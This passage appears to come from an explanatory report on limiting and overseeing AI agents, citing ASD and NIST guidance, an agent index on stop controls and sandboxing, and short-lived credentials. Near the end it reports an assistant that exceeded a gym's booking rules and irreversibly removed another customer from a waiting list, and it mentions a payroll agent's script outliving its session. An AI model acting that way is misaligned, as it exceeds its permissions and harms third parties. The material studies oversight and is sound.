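Government agencies now recommend most of these limits. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. ASD advises organisations to introduce agents in stages, use them only for low-risk tasks, control their privileges strictly and monitor them continuously. In July, ASD also recommended logging what agents do and having ways to interrupt or halt them.

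Practice is less consistent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Twenty had a documented way for users to pause or stop them, but four that worked autonomously had none. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Nine of the 30 agents had documented sandboxing, and twelve either had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached their limit.

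Some of these products may have protections that their makers don't describe, and others may have gained them since. Protections are also uneven in developers' internal use. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic reports that it runs its internal agents with combinations of sandboxing and lists of approved websites, but that only some are sandboxed.

Most of these measures apply to the agent while it works. A stop button on the payroll agent would not have stopped the script, which was already scheduled.

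Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, could extend a limit on the process to the artifact. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving agents credentials that last only a short time. If the payroll agent's database password expired at the end of its twenty minutes, a script that relied on it would fail the next night. Someone would then have to decide what access the script should have, and for how long. NIST is still working out the rules. In February it opened a consultation with a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. According to Biometric Update, the consultation covers whether an agent's identity should be permanent or tied to a task, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke its credentials.

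*ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (GovTech Review, 2026) describes an incident in August in which someone in Australia asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back. Narrower permissions that let each customer change only their own bookings would have blocked the removal, whatever the assistant was trying to do.
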